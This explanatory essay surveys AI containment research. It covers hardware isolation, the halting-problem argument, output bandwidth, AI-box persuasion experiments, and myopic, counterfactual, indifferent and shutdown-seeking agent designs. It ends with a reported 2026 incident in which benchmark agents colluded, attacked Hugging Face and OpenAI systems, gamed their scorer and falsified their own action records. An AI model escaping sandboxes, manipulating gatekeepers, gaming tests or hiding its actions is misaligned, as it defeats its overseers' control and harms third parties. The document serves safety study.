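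Moving to a stricter level is deliberately easier than moving to a looser one. Five of seven human administrators must agree to loosen the isolation, but three are enough to tighten it. The hypervisor can tighten it without their approval but can never loosen it. Many failures also lead to more isolation. For example, the system goes offline if the hypervisor and the administrators' console lose contact.

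Guillotine is a proposal, and its trusted base is still large. It includes specially made chips, the hypervisor software (which Mickens and colleagues want developers to verify formally), the physical switches, and a detector that decides when the AI is misbehaving. The paper treats this detector as a black box and only sketches how it might work. The physical separation works whether or not the detector does. But if the detector and the administrators both miss a dangerous act, the AI stays at the standard level with its normal connections, and the switches and flooding are never used. A verified framework doesn't need to recognise bad behaviour, because its policy rules out the same effects however the AI behaves.

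The hardware also depends on people. Mickens and colleagues worried that an AI might manipulate technicians into altering its machines or adding new ones, so they called for tamper-resistant equipment and regular in-person inspections.

### How much an unproved barrier is worth

A flaw in the trusted base matters only if the system inside can find it. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a measurement of a similar skill in current models. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest simulated company network, which had stronger security controls than an earlier one and in which the builders had not planted a way in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network's preparation included an analysis of likely threats and a review of its security design.

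Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No model had completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did.

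The conditions favoured the models. The testers had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' use for hacking, and as Thesis9 pointed out, no security team was watching and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The result doesn't show that the public version could break into a real company. It also doesn't show what the models would choose to do, because breaking in was their assigned task.

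A company network also differs from an AI box because it has to provide many services to many people, while a box can offer little beyond one narrow connection. The result may therefore overstate how easily the same models could get out of a well-designed box. People often trust a barrier because competent people designed and reviewed it and knew of no way through. The result still weakens that reason, since all of this was presumably true of the company network too.

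If operators rely on testing and review to show that a barrier is secure, they have to keep reassessing it as AI systems improve. A correct proof doesn't need reassessment, because it already covers every action a system could take. More capable systems are still better at finding flaws in whatever the proof leaves out, so it helps to keep that part small. A single-purpose machine with few parts and no network connection is likely to have fewer flaws for an AI to exploit than a general-purpose computer.

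Operators also sometimes open a connection on purpose. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access for a cyber test so that they would have a real attacker's tools. After some agents used it in ways the testers had not intended, AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered how it designed them. A proof that the agents could not break out of their test environment would not have helped, because AISI had already given them access to the internet.

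### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment of a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, is impossible in principle. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem has no general solution, which means that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever.

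Their argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect harm checker. Given any program and input, it always answers correctly whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program $T$, and write a new program that first runs $T$ in isolation and then, if $T$ stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people if $T$ stops, and harms nobody if $T$ runs forever.
4. The checker's answer about the new program therefore reveals whether $T$ stops. This would work for every $T$, which Turing proved impossible, so there can be no perfect harm checker.

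Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy would need a perfect harm checker. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, so checking only superintelligent programs is no easier than checking all programs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge said in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the proof is correct but that many press summaries drew too much from it. The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but engineers need to know about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. CSER compared this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but anyone can prove Pythagoras's theorem. Even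 *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that powerful AI systems can't be contained, grants that the proof succeeds "only for arbitrary programs".

CSER also questioned the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs, since its designers could build it not to. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accepted that no method can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but similarly argued that developers could build AI systems from operations already proven safe. They added that such a system should always stop after a finite number of steps.

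A more basic reply is that a box doesn't have to tell harmful programs from harmless ones. The proof defines containment as a strategy that stops everything harmful and allows everything harmless, and no strategy can do both. A checker that refuses every program it can't prove harmless will never let a harmful one through, though it will also refuse many harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that a small rate of error must remain even in the best case, but operators can ensure that every error is an unnecessary refusal.

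Operators can switch a machine off without predicting what its program will do. Cutting the power stops the program whether it would have finished in a minute or run forever. A time limit doesn't require prediction either, since we can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. The operators do need to be able to reach every machine on which the system is running, but that is a practical condition unrelated to Turing's theorem.

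The proof also assumes that the program can carry out some operation that harms people. In Moon and Varshney's method, the designer decides which operations exist. If none of them could harm anyone, a checker could return "harmless" every time without examining the AI.

Alfonseca and colleagues argued that formal verification works only for very restricted kinds of program, and that a superintelligence able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be one of them. This is a good objection to verifying the AI itself, but a weaker one to verifying the layer around it, which can be small and simple however complicated the AI is.

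The theorem does cause trouble at the output. Suppose the operators ask a boxed AI to write software and then run the software outside. The theorem shows that no filter can pass every safe program and block every dangerous one. The operators could accept only programs that come with a proof of safety that a computer can check. But somebody would have to define "safe", and for software that deals with people all over the world, this may be harder than the proof.

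### How much an answer can carry

Even a perfect barrier has to let the AI's answers out, and we can measure in bits how much information they can carry. If an AI can choose among $N$ different outputs, each output carries at most $\log_2 N$ bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry up to 17 bits, and a thousand-token answer can carry up to 17,000.

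| Output | Possible outputs | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A choice from 1,000 prepared options | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| One token | 131,072 | 17 bits |
| 1,000 tokens | about $3\times10^{5117}$ | 17,000 bits |

Most sequences of a thousand tokens are nonsense, so a thousand-token answer in readable English carries far less information than the maximum possible at that length. But a guarantee that doesn't depend on the system's motives has to use that maximum.

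Restricting the AI to a small output helps because the operators can prepare for everything it might choose. Before they ask a yes-or-no question, they can decide what they will do in either case and check that they could accept both outcomes. This would be tedious but possible with a thousand options. If the AI can write a thousand tokens, there are too many possible outputs to list, and it can give the operators something they had never considered, such as a design, a program or an argument.

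The number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how much harm it can do. If the question is whether a new drug is safe, a false yes could kill people. But the operators choose the question and know what depends on the answer, so they could also have the drug tested.

An answer can also carry more information if the AI controls anything else about it, such as its timing. If the AI can answer yes or no at any time in the next 1,000 seconds, and an observer can tell one second from another, the timing can carry almost 10 bits, compared with one bit for the answer itself. Following Lampson's principle, the operators can remove this channel by releasing every answer at a time they fixed beforehand. Repetition is harder to deal with. The answers to 17,000 yes-or-no questions can together carry as much information as a thousand tokens, although the operators still choose the questions and can stop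 whenever they like.

In some cases, a computer can read a long output instead of a person. If the operators want to know whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the AI can send its proof to a proof checker that reports only whether the proof is valid. The operators receive one bit, even if the proof is millions of bits long. Containment then depends on the checker working correctly, and the operators don't learn why the conjecture is true. No equivalent checker exists for a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so a person has to read the answer.

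### The people who read the answers

The best-known evidence on whether a boxed AI could persuade someone to release it comes from role-plays in which Yudkowsky played the AI. He talked with each gatekeeper by text for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing to let him out. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that an AI that only answers questions could still manipulate people.

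The role-plays show that some people who have promised to keep the box shut can be talked into opening it, but they don't support an estimate of how often this would happen. With three successes in five attempts, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate runs from about 15 to 95 per cent. Yudkowsky made all the attempts himself and didn't publish the conversations, so nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers. The gatekeepers were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and they knew that no real AI would escape if they gave in. A professional guarding a dangerous system might be much harder to persuade. But a more capable AI might also argue better than Yudkowsky, with much more time and a great many gatekeepers to learn from.

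Controlled experiments can measure persuasion much more reliably, because they can compare people who talk to an AI with similar people who don't. AISI ran large-scale experiments on the persuasive power of conversational AI and published the results in Science. But changing somebody's opinion is a different task from getting a trained gatekeeper to break a rule. An AI might slightly shift the views of thousands of people without getting any of them to do something they had agreed not to do. It might also have little effect on most people and a strong effect on one, in which case the average would be a poor guide to how a single gatekeeper would respond.

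Guillotine has seven administrators so that it doesn't depend on one person. Even if an AI had the same chance of persuading each of them, and they all decided independently, it would still need five votes to loosen its isolation.

| Chance of persuading each administrator | Chance of getting five of seven votes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 0.5% |
| 60% | 42% |
| 80% | 85% |

Requiring five of seven administrators to approve any loosening of the isolation gives excellent protection if each one is hard to persuade. If the AI has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each administrator, which is the share of games that Yudkowsky won, the vote helps only a little. Above about 75 per cent, the AI is more likely to win over five of the seven than to persuade a single administrator who decides alone. If it does win over five, the other two can't tighten the isolation, because that takes three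 votes.

It is also optimistic to assume that the administrators would decide independently. An argument that convinces one may well convince the others, and those already persuaded may help the AI persuade the rest. If they all react in exactly the same way, seven administrators are no safer than one. It would help to choose people with different backgrounds and keep them from discussing the AI's arguments among themselves, though limiting discussion would also make it harder for them to warn each other.

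Narrow outputs and careful gatekeepers work better together. Yudkowsky had hours of free conversation to find out what would persuade each gatekeeper. An AI that can only say yes or no has far less opportunity to do that, and Alfonseca and colleagues mention this limit as a possible defence against manipulation. But such an AI couldn't explain its answers, and its operators will often want an explanation before acting on an answer.

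## Designs that give a system no reason to leave

People have to build, maintain and watch a barrier, and they may miss a flaw that a system trying to get out could find. Several researchers have therefore looked for objectives that would leave a system with nothing to gain outside. They have proposed rewarding a system for scoring well before the door opens, for giving a correct answer that nobody reads, or for being shut down. Another proposal gives the system the same reward whether or not somebody presses a stop button.

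### An AI that counts only the current episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic AI (BoMAI). It is myopic because its objective counts only what happens within a short, fixed episode. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives it a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the room's only door ends the episode before the door moves, and BoMAI then gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

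At each point BoMAI chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward for the rest of the episode. For an episode of $m$ steps, with reward $r_j$ at step $j$, this is

$$V=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j\right]$$

Suppose an episode has ten steps and BoMAI earns 0.8 at each step for useful work. After three steps, it thinks of a way to talk the operator into opening the door. Once outside, it could take control of its own rewards and get the maximum reward of 1 at every step of the next thousand episodes.

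| Plan | This episode | Next thousand episodes | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 8 | 8,000 | 8,008 |
| Get the door opened after three steps | 2.4 | 10,000 | 10,002.4 |

BoMAI keeps working because it counts only the reward from the current episode, whereas an agent that added up reward across all episodes would leave the room. Cohen and colleagues presented BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence, since power outside the room can't increase its reward for the current episode.

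The sum also shows that BoMAI isn't averse to influencing the outside world. Suppose it works through all ten steps and also persuades the operator to do something for it the next day. It earns 8 with or without the persuasion, so it has no reason to attempt or avoid it. If the answer that most impresses the operator would do damage outside, BoMAI will still give it. It may also try to manipulate the operator into giving higher rewards inside the room.

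BoMAI also has to learn that its rewards are final when the door opens, which is difficult to ensure. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, which somebody could alter later. BoMAI might learn instead that its real reward is whatever the memory finally contains, and trick the operator into starting an outside process that changes the memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this theory fits BoMAI's experience exactly as well as the correct one.

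Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by making BoMAI favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. Each model has a small amount of memory during an episode and an unlimited amount between episodes. A model that needs $\ell$ cells during the episode starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. If $\beta$ is one half, needing ten extra cells cuts a model's starting weight to about a thousandth. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the door opens. An agent that plans with such a model will predict that nothing outside can affect its current rewards.

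They proved that, with a severe enough penalty, BoMAI will almost certainly end up using only models in which influence outside earns it nothing. The proof assumes that:

- the true workings of the world are among the models BoMAI considers;
- any sufficiently accurate model in which its rewards depend on what it causes outside needs more memory during the episode than a perfectly accurate model does;
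- nobody has tampered with the computer.

The memory assumption is the least familiar, and the evidence for it is thin. For *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter found the smallest neural network that did better than the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. Tasks described by two or three numbers needed networks 8 to 20 units wide, while two tasks described by 24 numbers needed widths of 400 and 1,600. They said this showed only that the assumption can be tested. A closer test would compare one environment with a larger one that contains it, but they found no data of that kind.

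In theory, BoMAI is capable as well as safe. When it expects to learn a lot, it hands whole episodes to a human mentor, who chooses its actions. Cohen and colleagues proved that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would and needs the mentor less and less. But it considers so many possible worlds that no real computer could run it, and the safety guarantee applies only after it has learned enough.

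For the period before that, they argued informally that BoMAI should soon notice that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside to make elaborate plans there. This is reasonable for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model has read a great deal about the outside world before anyone puts it in a room.

Cohen and colleagues also considered whether BoMAI might blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it receives high rewards. They argued that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. They were less worried about answers that are convincing but wrong, because operators could find the mistakes and try again. That works well enough for a faulty proof, but less well for a drug that patients have already taken. One variant puts two AIs in the room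 to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early.

### An oracle that earns nothing when people read its answer

BoMAI still has a reason to impress the person who reads its output. Armstrong and O'Rourke removed this motive too in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). They pessimistically assumed that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, knows at least one message that would persuade its readers to release it, and would ordinarily value release above everything else.

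Their counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Each time it answers, there is a small chance of an "erasure", in which the computer hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and scores the hidden answer for accuracy. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets 0 and shuts down before people see what it wrote. Its reward is

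$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

$F$ is the quantity the system has to predict, $o$ is its answer, and $S$ is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score for an honest estimate. $I_E$ is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

Suppose erasures happen 1 per cent of the time, an accurate prediction scores 10, and the message that would get the oracle released scores 0 as a prediction. The accurate answer has an expected reward of 0.1. The message has an expected reward of 0, because the oracle gets no reward when people read its answer and the message scores 0 when they don't. The oracle can't predict erasures, so it gives the accurate answer every time, and people read 99 per cent of its answers.

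The oracle's answers describe a world in which nobody has read them, which suits some questions well. An engineer who asks when a pump will fail needs to know when it would fail without a warning, even though the engineer then repairs it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming the causes of the reward. The oracle gains nothing by making its own predictions come true, because the state of the actual world doesn't affect its reward.

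For other questions, the same feature makes the answers wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the prediction stayed hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 25 down to 0. When investors saw it, a company earned 70 per cent of its original profit plus 60 per cent of the predicted one. The network learned to predict the hidden cases almost perfectly, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For the top company, a prediction of 25 would be correct if hidden, but publishing it would raise the actual profit to 32.5.

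The design also restricts what people can ask. The automatic system must be able to check the answer, so if the question is whether a treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment after every erasure. The oracle must not be able to tamper with the scoring. The operators must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle would be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer, and the two could influence events through each other.

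*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world that the oracle uses for planning. The operators would then never have to lose an answer, but the oracle would have to plan for that world instead of the real one.

### An agent that doesn't mind being stopped

Both of these designs are for systems that answer questions. An agent that carries out long projects needs some other reason to accept control. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. An intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives or the guard. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it would have no reason to take control of either.

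In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues developed this idea for an AI with a shutdown button. They called an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or turn it off. They wanted the AI to shut down when somebody presses the button, to neither prevent nor cause the press, to build only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise to pursue its normal goal.

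A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the AI, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button. The AI can deceive them, which cuts the probability to 10 per cent, or provoke them, which raises it to 90 per cent. Either action reduces the value of normal operation to 9.

| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Deceive | Provoke |
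|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With no reward for shutting down, the AI deceives the programmers to stay on. With a reward of 20, it provokes them into shutting it down. It doesn't try to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed when the reward equals the value of continuing to run, but that value keeps changing. An AI that unexpectedly won the lottery would have more to lose from shutdown than the day before.

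Soares and colleagues therefore examined a reward that adjusts itself. Let $U_N$ be the AI's utility from normal operation and $U_S$ its utility from shutting down properly. After the AI takes action $a$ and somebody presses the button, it gets $U_S+f(a)$, where

$$f(a)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{not pressed},a]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid\text{pressed},a]$$

The first term gives the AI the utility it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The AI's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button, and it provably won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

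They also found two serious failures. One is that the AI has no reason to keep its other machines under control, because the adjustment cancels any loss that occurs after the shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the AI writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery respond to the button would take even a moment's work, the AI won't do it, however dangerous the machinery would be after a shutdown.

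The other failure is what Soares and colleagues called managing the news. Suppose the AI gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, it expects 5, but it could build a small arm that presses the AI's button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected utility without a press is 10, and the adjustment gives the AI the same amount when there is a press. The AI therefore expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An AI that couldn't reach the button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad news, so that the programmers would press it. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might fix this, but they found the problem of other machines harder.

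An AI that is indifferent to its stop button still has a reason to escape if more computing power outside would help with its normal goal. Until someone presses the button, it acts exactly like an ordinary agent that believes nobody will. Indifference can even make it more willing to attempt escape. In the earlier example with three outcomes outside, an even chance of shutdown halved the share of goals that favour an escape attempt. If the shutdown comes from pressing this button, an indifferent AI ignores that risk and the share goes back up. The operators could stop it more easily, but the threat of shutdown would no longer deter it.

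Later proposals have tried to repair or replace indifference. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that it meets all the requirements except the one about other machines, and an extension to cover that one. It also discusses Thornley's proposal that an agent should compare only histories of the same length, so that it has no reason to lengthen its own history by avoiding shutdown. One objection is that such an agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also uses incomplete preferences, which leave some options unranked, to design an agent that neither blocks nor causes its own shutdown.

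*The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes stable indifference to correction as an unsolved design problem, but it cites the 2015 paper for this, so it is weak evidence against the newer proposals. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) questions whether the problem is as general as those who posed it supposed. It argues that staying on could help with one of an agent's goals and still be bad for its goals as a whole, which is similar to Thorstad's reason for not robbing a bank.

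### An AI that wants to be switched off

Indifference requires a delicate balance between two goals. An alternative is to make shutdown what the AI wants most. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, showed that a very small change can do this in theory. They studied idealised agents related to AIXI and treated death as a reward of zero forever.

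Suppose such an agent expects a reward of 0.5 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its future is worth 5 and death is worth 0, so it avoids death. Subtracting 1 from every reward except the zero for death makes its future worth −5, so it seeks death. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment will avoid an action that certainly kills it if its rewards are never negative, and will take such an action if its rewards are always negative. An agent that has to learn about its environment is less predictable. It grows more confident that it will survive on its present course, whatever the real danger, but may still believe that some other action would kill it.

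In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose, as a safety measure, giving an AI the single final goal of being shut down, in surroundings that make this hard to achieve until it has done useful work or developed a dangerous ability. For example, the operators could lock a robot in a room and put a shutdown button just outside the door. If the robot learns to escape, it presses the button and is shut down. If the operators are worried about hacking, they can put the button in a safe with a cryptographic lock and open the safe themselves once the AI has completed enough tasks.

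This AI has a reason to leave its room, but only to reach the button that shuts it down. Goldstein and Robinson argued that the goal of shutting down also avoids the problem with Bostrom's paperclip task, in which the AI never stops checking that it has succeeded. While the AI is still thinking, it knows that it hasn't succeeded yet, and once it has shut down it can't check anything.

One objection to an AI that wants to be shut down is that it will manipulate or frighten people into switching it off. Soares and colleagues had warned that such an AI might deliberately do harm for this purpose. Goldstein and Robinson replied that people could shut it down and build the next version so that it gains less from misbehaving. For example, they could use a slow shutdown, quickly cutting the AI's computing power until it can do almost nothing, but delaying the final shutdown it wants. This reply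 works for an AI that annoys its users with disturbing pictures, but it is less reassuring if the first attempt at manipulation does something irreversible.

They also noted that a shutdown-seeking AI might resist attempts to change its goal, because losing the goal would make shutdown less likely. It would therefore not be corrigible, even though it would not resist being turned off.

### Two sandboxes and an off switch

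Conitzer arranged these pieces as one sandbox inside another. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a limited channel. The operators deliberately make this sandbox weak enough that any ability that would worry them is enough to break it. They make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and put a simple, fast off switch between the two. The AI's main goal is to reach the switch and press it, and its secondary goal is to be helpful if it can't.

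Suppose the operators worry that the AI will gain free access to the internet. They could set up a public website, tell the AI its address, and have a single visit open the inner sandbox. An AI that gained access could then get what it most wants before using the internet for anything else. The website might also catch an AI that has learned to manipulate people, since it could get someone to visit the site. For other dangerous skills, Conitzer suggested puzzles that are easier than using the skill to do harm. For example, an AI that could solve a hard enough puzzle about people's thoughts would get access to the switch before it could manipulate its users effectively.

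Most of Conitzer's own objections are about what the AI might do before it presses the button. If earlier training taught it to complete every task, it might delay to finish the secondary task first, and make large changes in the world to do so. It might also delay to arrange the world so that its attempt can't fail. It could shut itself down in a dangerous way, such as by blowing up the world, or create other AIs to make sure it stays off. Conitzer would rule out some of these methods by making the AI's goal to shut down by pressing the button. But if the button didn't turn the AI off, the AI might keep pressing it, or gather resources to make sure the press had worked.

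Keeping the AI from the switch could also cause a problem. People may come to depend on the AI for essential work, and it may then find a way out and shut down. Restoring an older version might not help if the way out relied on a newly published discovery, because the older version could use it too. To avoid this, Conitzer proposes choosing exits that an AI will either find immediately or never find.

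An advanced AI might also start to care about something nobody specified, such as its own survival or the welfare of other AIs. Even an AI that only wants to shut down might try to help similar AIs shut down first because, under some theories of rational choice, its decision to help would be evidence that they would help it. A more ordinary worry is that the AI would spend all its time looking for the switch and none on its work. Conitzer thought designers could make it worthwhile for the AI to give up after a short search.

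Conitzer also set out what would have to be true for the plan to be safe. For every dangerous level of ability:

1. A lower level must be enough to break out of the inner sandbox.
2. People must test an AI between those two levels before they build anything stronger.
3. That AI must immediately break out and press the switch.
4. People must then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, because any dangerous AI would have had a weaker predecessor that switched itself off and ended the programme. Conitzer called the assumptions strong and meant them to show how difficult a foolproof arrangement would be.

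Suppose we measure ability on a single scale, where the inner sandbox fails at 60 and an AI becomes dangerous at 80. If developers go straight from an AI at 55 to one at 85, the first AI that can reach the switch can also break out of the outer sandbox. Jumps like this seem possible, because OpenAI's models went abruptly from failing every time on AISI's hardest simulated network to succeeding in every completed run. The fourth condition depends on people, who could respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again, and would have a strong commercial reason to do so.

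### Why the motive needs a barrier

Soares and colleagues argued against relying on restraint. They thought it unwise to build a system "that wants to resist its creators but cannot". They compared this to designing a toaster that would burn the bread, then adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. On this view, a system with good motives should not need a barrier.

The room around BoMAI removes its motive to reach outside by ensuring that nothing out there can change the rewards for the current episode. Without the room, a myopic agent could still gain from the outside. Suppose that after three steps BoMAI finds a hidden channel to somebody who can immediately set its remaining rewards to 1. Using the channel brings its total for the episode to $2.4+7=9.4$, compared with 8 for honest work, so it will use the channel.

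The motive still makes it easier for the barrier to contain BoMAI, because BoMAI has no use for a leak that would help it only after the episode ends. If the episode lasts ten minutes, a covert channel that needs 17 minutes to carry a short note is useless to BoMAI, though it could be very useful to an agent that plans for next year. The operators can therefore concentrate on fast leaks, as long as they are right about the objective.

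Conitzer's design also depends on containment. If the AI could reach the switch from the start, it would press the switch and do no work. If the outer sandbox were as weak as the inner one, the AI might escape into the world before it found the switch. The counterfactual oracle needs a barrier too, though a smaller one. The computer must actually hide the answer when an erasure occurs, and the oracle must not be able to reach the scoring system.

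These designs therefore combine technical and motive-based containment, but the two don't fail independently. Two locks that each fail 1 per cent of the time would both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures were unrelated. But if a single flaw in BoMAI's room both opens a channel to the outside and gives BoMAI a reason to use it, BoMAI's motives add no protection against that flaw.

### From a written objective to a trained one

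All the proofs start with an agent defined to have a particular objective. BoMAI, for example, picks the action with the highest expected reward for the episode. Developers of current AI systems usually train a network instead, rewarding or correcting its behaviour until it does well. As Turner pointed out about his own theorem, a reward used in training needn't become the goal of the finished system. Training a network in ten-minute episodes therefore doesn't prove that its goals are limited to the current ten minutes.

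Shutdown seems easier to train as a goal than most, because developers can give the AI a large reward each time it presses a shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson saw several ways this could still go wrong. The AI might learn to value the button itself and disconnect it so it can keep pressing it. It might learn to value the number of shutdowns and arrange to be restarted. It might regard its copies as part of itself and try to destroy them all, which could be very dangerous for everyone nearby.

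*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way this design could fail, in which the AI comes to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake. Suppose shutdown is worth 1 and the AI has learned to count each step towards it as worth 0.1. If it can keep taking such steps without shutting down, 20 of them would be worth 2, so it would have a reason to stay on even though it was trained to seek shutdown.

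Training might also help. According to *The Veto Variable*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility could be self-correcting, because an AI that is roughly willing to accept correction would help its developers fix the ways in which it isn't. Training that rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown might then produce a stable disposition without a perfect formula. This mechanism is plausible and would make the failures of exact indifference less important. But no result yet shows whether training tends to produce this disposition or to make a system protect whatever goals it already has.

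## What systems have done in confinement, and why

Nobody can yet work out an AI system's goals from its training, so the best evidence about whether such systems would stay in a box is what they do when they find a way out. The best-documented case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. The test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to talk to other agents. The sandboxes had one opening, a shared service from which the agents could install software.

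Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found that they could leave each other messages through the shared service, and within days they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found ways to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found working login details that somebody had left exposed online for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By the next afternoon about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company's servers.

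Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents then turned to OpenAI's own research computers, and had gained administrator access to one cluster by the time the company traced the activity on 19 and 20 July. About 95 per cent of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

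### What the agents were after

Later investigations corrected the initial impression that the agents had stolen answers and benefited from them. Three days after OpenAI disclosed its involvement, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported in TIME that the agents had obtained information that helped them score higher.

Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, which gave them the right answer to any task. But some had read the paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. Many had tasks in which no attack through that flaw could work. They therefore set out to deceive the scorer. To do that, they needed to know how it worked, and they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

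The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so they could have submitted the answers they already had and received the same scores without the break-in.

METR used AI to analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons for joining.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
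|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason for about 60 of the 100 was to understand the scorer or get its code. For about 30 it was to find solutions or records of other agents' work, although METR thought the two reasons were often hard to tell apart. OpenAI gave the search for solutions more weight than METR did, calling it a primary driver of the incident, but on both accounts the agents were trying to pass a test.

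The numbers are rough because GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, sorted the reasons, and METR had little time to check its work. The investigators noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which could make the motives look more innocent than they were. Their study stopped at 13 July, so it doesn't cover the later attack on OpenAI's own computers.

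The agents' attempts to hide their actions fit the same motive. At least 20 per cent of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent managed it in small tests. In the cases METR saw, they were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks that blocked them, but rarely about escaping human notice. A system trying to escape its operators would have had more reason to worry about the people who could switch it off.

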